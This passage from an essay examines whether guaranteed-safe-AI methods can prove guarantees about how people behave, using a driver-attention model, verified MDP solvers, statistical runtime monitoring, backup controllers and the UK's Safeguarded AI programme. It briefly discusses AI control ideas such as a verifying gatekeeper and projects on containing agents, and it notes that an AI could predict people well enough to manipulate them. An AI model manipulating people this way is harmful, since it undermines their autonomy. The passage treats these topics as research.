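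In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) proved this algorithm correct in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. They then derived low-level code from the proof. The code uses ordinary computer arithmetic and always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. This care seems justified, since they report that the published instructions for a rival algorithm had an omission that affected one of 78 benchmark models, and that an existing tool's interval iteration for expected rewards fails to converge on some inputs.

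On 49 benchmark problems with between 1 million and 100 million states, the verified code ran about as fast as unverified versions and finished every problem within ten minutes. Some parts of the tool remain unverified, including the code that reads the model and the step that merges states. The proof guarantees that the bounds are correct, but their convergence is guaranteed only for exact arithmetic. The proof also covers only the probability of reaching a state. The driver's long-run average would need a different proof, although a developer could restate a requirement as the probability that a driver loses touch for several minutes in a row on one journey.

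*Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2022) is closer to the step that derives the driver's behaviour. It verifies four methods for finding the best decision rule when future rewards count for less than immediate ones, and corrects a mistake in a textbook proof. Exact fractions kept the results reliable but grew longer with every round. With exact value iteration, the program solved 24 of 47 benchmark problems within the four hours allowed for each.

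A fast, unverified program then ran every round but the last. The verified program ran the last round and checked that the answer was close enough to optimal. This solved 40 of the 47 with the same guarantee. The check works because, as in the earlier error bound, a small change in the last round limits the distance from the true solution. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) similarly uses a verified checker on the results of an outside optimisation program, for models whose states consist of several variables.

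These solvers assume a decision maker who always takes the best action, whereas the structural driver also responds to shocks. The smoothed Bellman equation contains logarithms and exponentials, which exact fractions cannot represent, so a verified version would need safe upper and lower bounds for both. Kohlen and colleagues' rounding method could supply part of this, but it currently handles only non-negative numbers, and the driver's payoffs include −0.825. Adding a large enough constant to every payoff would make them all non-negative without changing any choice. The convergence argument for the smoothed equation already exists on paper, so the remaining work is to formalize it in Isabelle and prove the bounds on the exponentials.

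## Wording the guarantee, watching it in use, and choosing an alternative

Even a verifier that makes no errors proves only that *if* drivers respond to the software as the structural model describes, they watch the road in at least 60% of minutes. A developer who advertises the 60% without the "if" promises more than anyone has proved. In a post on world models, researchers at the University of York asked whether such a model can represent the assumptions and operating limits on which a safety claim depends. A developer who models people can publish the model's assumptions next to the guarantee, with the evidence for each and the consequences if that assumption is wrong.

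### The guarantee as a conditional

Most of the assumptions can be wrong in one direction without breaking the guarantee. Drivers who underrate the warnings watch more than well-informed ones, so the guarantee needs only an upper limit on how highly drivers rate the warnings. Impatient drivers care less about staying aware and so react less when the warnings make awareness easier to regain, which means the discount factor also needs only an upper limit.

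With a lower limit on m, the cost of being out of touch, drivers can overrate the warnings by more before the proof fails, but a lower limit takes more evidence to support. If m is really 0, a trial of the weaker version needs about 150 drivers for an 80% chance of ruling out m = 0.4, and about 600 for the same chance of ruling out m = 0.2.

A developer who pays for the larger trial could word the guarantee like this:

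> In the long run, users of this version watch the road in at least 60% of minutes, if the seven assumptions below hold.

| Assumption | Evidence | Share watching in an example where it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs: being out of touch costs at most 0.2 | Trial of the weaker version | 55.0% if the cost is 0.5 |
| Beliefs: drivers think the warnings work at most 61% of the time | Repeated surveys of users | 51.5% if they think the warnings always work |
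| Patience: the discount factor is at most 0.9 a minute | Behaviour near a countdown to handing back control | 57.7% if it is close to 1 |
| Shocks: a Gumbel distribution with an unchanged scale, independent each minute | Choices in situations with known rewards; lengths of glances away | 56.4% if the scale grows by half |
| Invariance: using the software does not change drivers' tastes | Returning a random group to the old software | 49.5% if watching becomes less rewarding by 0.344 |
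| AI policy: warnings work at least half the time and do not adapt to drivers | Engineers' measurements; a fixed release | 58.4% if they work 40% of the time and beliefs stay at 61% |
| Population: users resemble the drivers in the trial | Comparison of buyers with participants | 56.7% if a quarter of users have a cost of 1 |

Each figure in the last column comes from solving the model again with one assumption broken and the cost, belief and discount factor otherwise at their limits. If an assumption is false, the proof is still mathematically valid, but it no longer applies to the real drivers. The real share may still be above 60%. For example, if m is 0 and beliefs are correct, the forecast is 65.5%, so another assumption can be somewhat wrong without the share falling below 60%.

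The evidence is stronger for some of the seven assumptions than for others. Engineers can measure the warnings before the release, but nobody can test whether months of use change drivers' tastes until some drivers have used the software for months. The developer should say this in the guarantee, so that the invariance assumption doesn't look as well supported as the others. If each of the seven has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all of them hold could be as low as 65%, however sound the proof is.

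Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this kind of doubt. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. With one-minute steps and ε at one in a thousand, that is 94% for an hour of driving and 37% for a thousand minutes. The formula suits errors that occur at random moments, such as a sensor fault. But an error about people's payoffs is present from the first minute and affects the whole fleet, so if there is a 10% chance that m is too high, there is a 10% chance that the long-run guarantee was never true.

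### Observations that contradict the model

A camera in the car can record whether the driver is watching, but not whether the driver is aware. In the model, this is enough to recover both watching rates, p for aware drivers and q for drivers out of touch. A driver who has just watched is always aware, so the share of watched minutes followed by another watched minute is p. A driver who has just looked away is aware half the time, so the share of unwatched minutes followed by a watched minute is halfway between p and q. The two shares are 71.2% and 54.7% under the forecast for m = 0, and 66.7% and 50% at the edge of the specification.

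The model predicts that the odds of watching (the chance of watching divided by the chance of looking away) are four times as high for aware drivers as for those out of touch, for every value of m, every belief and every discount factor. The odds were 4 and 1 under the old software, and the forecast for the new software is 2.47 and 0.62. If spoken warnings made it easier to regain awareness, by 0.5 in the model's units, the ratio would fall to about 2.4, and the developer would know that the payoffs had changed. But the test cannot detect a change in taste that makes watching less rewarding by the same amount in both states, because this lowers both odds by the same factor. It also relies on the engineers' figure for how often the warnings work.

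### How long detection takes

Suppose the developer wants to know whether drivers will end up watching in 65.5% of minutes, as forecast, or in 51.4%, as the worry payoffs predict. The standard tool is a *likelihood ratio*, which here measures how many times more probable the observations are if the rate is 51.4% than if it is 65.5%. Each minute of looking away multiplies the ratio by 0.486/0.345, or 1.41, and each minute of watching multiplies it by 0.514/0.655, or 0.78. If the true rate is 51.4%, the ratio reaches 100 after about 110 independent observations on average. A smaller shortfall takes more observations to detect, with about 450 needed to tell 58.6% from 65.5%.

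If the forecast is right and the observations are independent, the ratio has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a threshold of 100, however long the developer keeps checking. This follows from a result that Jean Ville published in 1939.

Successive minutes from one driver are not independent. A driver who watches is aware a minute later and so more likely to watch again. In the model, this raises the requirement from 110 minutes to about 150. Real dependence is stronger, since a phone call or a dull stretch of motorway can last for many minutes, and some people habitually look at their phones more than others. If drivers' own averages vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, as in the earlier trial, the developer needs about 11 drivers, each observed long enough to measure that driver's average, and even a thousand hours from a single driver would not replace them. Treating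 the minutes as independent would also push the false-alarm rate above 1%, because one habitual phone user could set off the alarm.

Slow learning causes a worse delay. Drivers who learn only from experience start out watching 76.5% of the time, whichever payoffs they have. If the earlier learner, who remembers 1,000 minutes of the old software, has the worry payoffs, their watching takes about 43 hours of driving to fall to the forecast 65.5%. It takes about 90 hours, or three months at an hour a day, to fall below 60%.

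For those first 43 hours the driver watches more than forecast, so a likelihood ratio that starts on release day builds up strong evidence for the guarantee. Later evidence against it would take a very long time to outweigh this. The usual remedy, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is to reset the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Over a long enough period the resets make a false alarm certain, so the threshold has to be higher than 100.

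The developer can do better by comparing drivers with the path that the learning model predicts instead of its end point. After roughly 60 hours of driving, a learner thinks the warnings work about a quarter of the time. The model predicts that drivers with the enjoyment payoffs will then watch 70.8% of the time and those with the worry payoffs 63.8%. About 40 drivers are enough to detect that gap while both groups still meet the requirement. The comparison depends on knowing how fast people learn, which is another reason to survey them.

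### Withdrawing the guarantee

In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of an autonomous vehicle, monitors check during operation whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they do not, the vehicle takes a backup action before any harm occurs. Engineers prove that the backup system meets a smaller specification under weaker assumptions. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes a similar design in which engineers certify the main controller, the monitor and the backup controller as a single system.

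With people involved, the backup must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. That counts against returning everyone to the old software, which is safe only if drivers' tastes have not changed. A car that slows down and stops when the driver ignores it for too long needs no such assumption. The developer could act in stages:

1. When the ratio reaches 10, pause new installations and survey users about the warnings.
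2. When it reaches the alarm threshold, or the odds ratio is clearly not four, withdraw the 60% claim and switch on the stricter stopping rule.
3. Re-estimate the model on the new records and attempt a new proof.

Step 2 withdraws only the claims that relied on the failed assumption. The guarantee that drivers begin at least half their minutes aware does not depend on what they choose to do, so it still holds as long as the warnings work.

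### What else a developer could do

A structural model takes a lot of evidence to support, and for some questions a developer has a cheaper option.

| Approach | What it needs | What it can promise | When it beats a structural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on behaviour | Evidence that the limits hold under the new AI policy | The specification, for all behaviour within the limits | The specification tolerates almost any behaviour |
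| Small changes | A fitted decision rule and a history of similar changes | A good short-term forecast | The change is small and brief |
| Staged trials | Willing users and time for them to adjust | A statistical bound for the version tested | There are few versions and errors are reversible |
| Learned simulators | Large records of behaviour | Plausible scenarios, without a bound | The aim is to find failures, not to rule them out |

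The 60% requirement can be proved from limits on behaviour, without knowing why drivers watch. It holds as long as neither watching rate falls by more than 14 points from its old value of 80% or 50%. The 14-point limit still has to be justified, and records from the old software cannot justify it, for the reason Lucas gave. The structural model is one way to do so, since it predicts falls of 9 and 12 points if m is 0. Direct limits are the better choice where they can be so wide that nobody disputes them, as with the car that stops itself.

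Keeping changes small is the approach closest to what central banks do. In 2003 Eric Leeper and Tao Zha called a policy intervention *modest* if it does not noticeably shift people's beliefs about how policy works, and argued that fitted relations can forecast the effects of modest interventions. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, accept this over short horizons. They note that when an intervention is large or long, forward-looking people eventually learn that the central bank is no longer following its old rule, and adjust. Even the eight-quarter path they calculated for American interest rates from the start of 2006 was not modest, because it would have required large surprises in one quarter after another.

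If a developer makes a large change in many small steps and refits the decision rule after each, every forecast error may be small, but the errors can still all be in the same direction. Suppose the warnings go from never working to working half the time in ten equal steps, and drivers adjust fully after each step. Each forecast from the refitted rule is then wrong by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. But every forecast predicts that watching will rise, and over the ten steps it falls from 71.4% to 65.5%.

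Fitted rules could also survive large changes if people already follow rules designed for an uncertain world. In *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, Marcellino and Salmon (2002) argue that rational people would allow for changes in government policy when first choosing how to behave, and that a rule built to work under a wide range of policies need not change when one policy replaces another. A driver who looks up every few seconds, whatever the car does, follows such a rule. Marcellino and Salmon say this theory needs empirical support, and the driver records are evidence against it, since drivers watched more when they were aware.

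Kitagawa and Martinalli also discuss a way to handle announced changes without a full structural model. In 2023, Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf, and separately Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters, showed how to forecast the effect of a new policy rule in a large class of linear models by combining measured responses to several distinct policy shocks, including news about future policy. A developer could imitate this by telling randomly chosen drivers how the warnings will behave next month and recording what they do now. The method needs several such experiments, and it requires responses to scale in proportion to the change. Kitagawa and Martinalli also warn against choosing between policies on best estimates alone. In their simulations with unannounced changes, doing so gave a median expected regret (the loss compared with the best possible choice) almost eight times that of a rule that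 allowed for uncertainty in the estimates.

Staged trials need the least theory. The developer gives the new version to a few hundred drivers, waits, and then widens the release. If 200 drivers average 65.5% after they have adjusted, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the average for such drivers is above 63.7%, without assuming anything about payoffs, beliefs or shocks. For a single version that people learn quickly, a staged trial gives stronger evidence than any structural forecast.

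The trial has to run longer than the learning takes, though, and every new version needs its own trial. A developer with 200 candidate versions could use the structural model to choose two or three worth trying. Small trials also miss effects that depend on everyone changing at once. In the adaptive software described earlier, which spoke only while the fleet's attention was below 68%, a few hundred drivers could not move the fleet's average enough to reveal the second equilibrium. Small trials cannot rule out rare harms either, because showing with 95% confidence that crashes happen less than once in a million miles takes about 3 million miles without a crash.

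### Simulated people

Machine learning offers simulators of whole populations. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained simulated households to copy the behaviour recorded in household data. They then adjusted the parameters of the surrounding economic model until the simulated economy matched national statistics. The simulated and observed distributions of household consumption overlapped by 94.9%, and one-year forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8% of actual output, consumption and productive capital. Sudden turning points, such as the 2020 pandemic, were harder to predict.

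The simulator's households are fitted decision rules, even though the economy around them has a structure. They respond to a new tax as households in the data did in similar-looking circumstances. A language model that tested tax policies in the simulator before choosing one achieved 10.29% higher output under a pandemic shock than it did without the simulator. This gain is also simulated, so the Lucas critique applies to it in full. In a test of government borrowing, the simulator reproduced only some of the short-run responses of a standard life-cycle model.

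A developer can also use a language model as a direct stand-in for a person, by describing the person to it and asking what they would do. In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked whether such answers reflect the same trade-offs as real choices. They took records of how 4,307 Americans divided their day between work, leisure, sleep and other activities, and asked five language models to divide the day for people with the same characteristics. They then fitted the same structural model to the records and to the language models' answers. This structural model gives each activity a weight that depends on the person's characteristics, and the activity's share of the day is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

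Comparing the fitted weights showed differences that comparing average hours could hide. For how characteristics affect working time, Claude 3.7 was the language model closest to real people, with a similarity of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Qwen 2.5 had negative similarity for all three activities compared. In the real data, being Black raised the weight on leisure. This effect was smaller in most of the language models and reversed in several. The companies have since replaced these language models, and newer ones may do better. A developer could test simulated drivers in the same way, checking whether their odds of watching differ by a factor of four before relying on anything else they do.

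A simulator is most useful when nobody can write down all the relevant states, as in open-ended conversation. It can reveal kinds of misuse or misunderstanding that the modeller never considered, and the modeller can add these to the structural model or the trial plan. But failing to find any does not put a bound on how people behave.

### Can guaranteed safe AI cover people at all?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that any of this amounts to a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked, and suggest mixing levels within one system, with strong models for the engineered parts and weaker ones for the social parts. The models would represent people as the sets of possible behaviours described earlier. Some critics argue that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple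 and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model merely makes these explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would show that accurate models are possible.

The last argument is weak when applied to people. An AI system may predict people well enough to manipulate them even if no one can extract a model from it that a verifier could use. A plan can also work with only a good guess about what people will do, but a proof needs a limit that they will not exceed.

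*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of that paper's authors, names two critiques as the most substantive. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, nobody could collect accurate enough data about starting conditions to prove strong guarantees for systems in the physical world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that a proof only moves the problem, because the developer then has to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not.

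Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British programme described below, replied to Dickson that the approach does not claim a failure rate of zero. The specification can contain probabilities, and the aim is to keep the probability of harm below a stated level. This answers the charge of overconfidence, but it does not explain where the probabilities for people's choices come from.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. For the driver, allowing every possible behaviour is sound but proves nothing useful about watching. Any narrower set, such as "m is at most 0.2", is an empirical estimate that a trial can support and later evidence can overturn. So the critics are right that nobody can prove a useful limit on human behaviour, and a guarantee that depends on such a limit is as uncertain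 as the limit itself.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection is more about where to spend effort. In the driver example, nearly all the work was finding out about drivers, and the proof took five lines, which supports him. But the proof also showed that the result depends on whether m is above or below 0.40, and that 4p + q has to be at least 3. The developer could not have learned from a list of worries how large a trial to run or what to monitor.

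In the same discussion, a critic said it was infeasible to make over-approximations both useful and sound. He welcomed plans for monitoring but thought monitoring would be pointless if a guarantee really existed. That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but a conditional one holds only if its conditions do, so it would be negligent not to monitor them. Another participant agreed that most of the programme was still at an early stage, but thought the part about securing software was worth keeping.

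The two sides agree more about narrow domains. Hatfield-Dodds mocked the idea of DNA synthesis machines that verify that a sequence is safe for humans, saying it would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues list a smaller task among the easy early projects, a machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. This specification concerns only what the machine does, so it needs no model of the human body. Developers can often avoid modelling people in the same way, for instance by guaranteeing that a warning sounds within half a second and leaving the driver's response to trials and monitoring. This does not help with an AI system that talks to people all day, because the harm may lie in how they respond.

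### Where the projects stand in late 2026

The largest public test of the approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original aim was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Nine British teams began work in April 2025 on areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project aimed to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries across the power grid. Its guarantees would probably have depended partly on when households choose to use these devices.

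The programme has since moved away from such applications. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then its director, explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than he expected, so funding a dedicated team to build specialised AI no longer made sense. His leading candidate for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall. By May 2026, when his successor, Ammann, set out the revised plan, the programme had moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools for modelling and proof. She also thought international agreement on a "gatekeeper", a verified system that would control what powerful AI may do, had become less likely. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

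ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical and industrial systems, although the existing ones will run to completion. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, including ones on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. A further £20 million call, listed in ARIA's *Funding opportunities*, offers three to six teams about £2.5 to £3.5 million each for software with machine-checked proofs of its security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

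These projects involve people mainly as attackers. A proof about code can let an attacker try anything within stated powers, as the unrestricted encoding did with the driver. This works for attackers because good code can block an attack whatever the attacker wants, but no software can make a driver watch the road. In a recent project of the same kind, Google DeepMind used an AI system called AlphaProof Code to verify parts of the Signal messaging protocol in four weeks, as UA.News reported in *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, citing Ars Technica.

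The British programme still includes human behaviour on its longer list of applications. Ammann names epidemiology and macroeconomics among the later ones, and suggests that for models in these fields the goal may have to shift from proving correctness to checking consistency.
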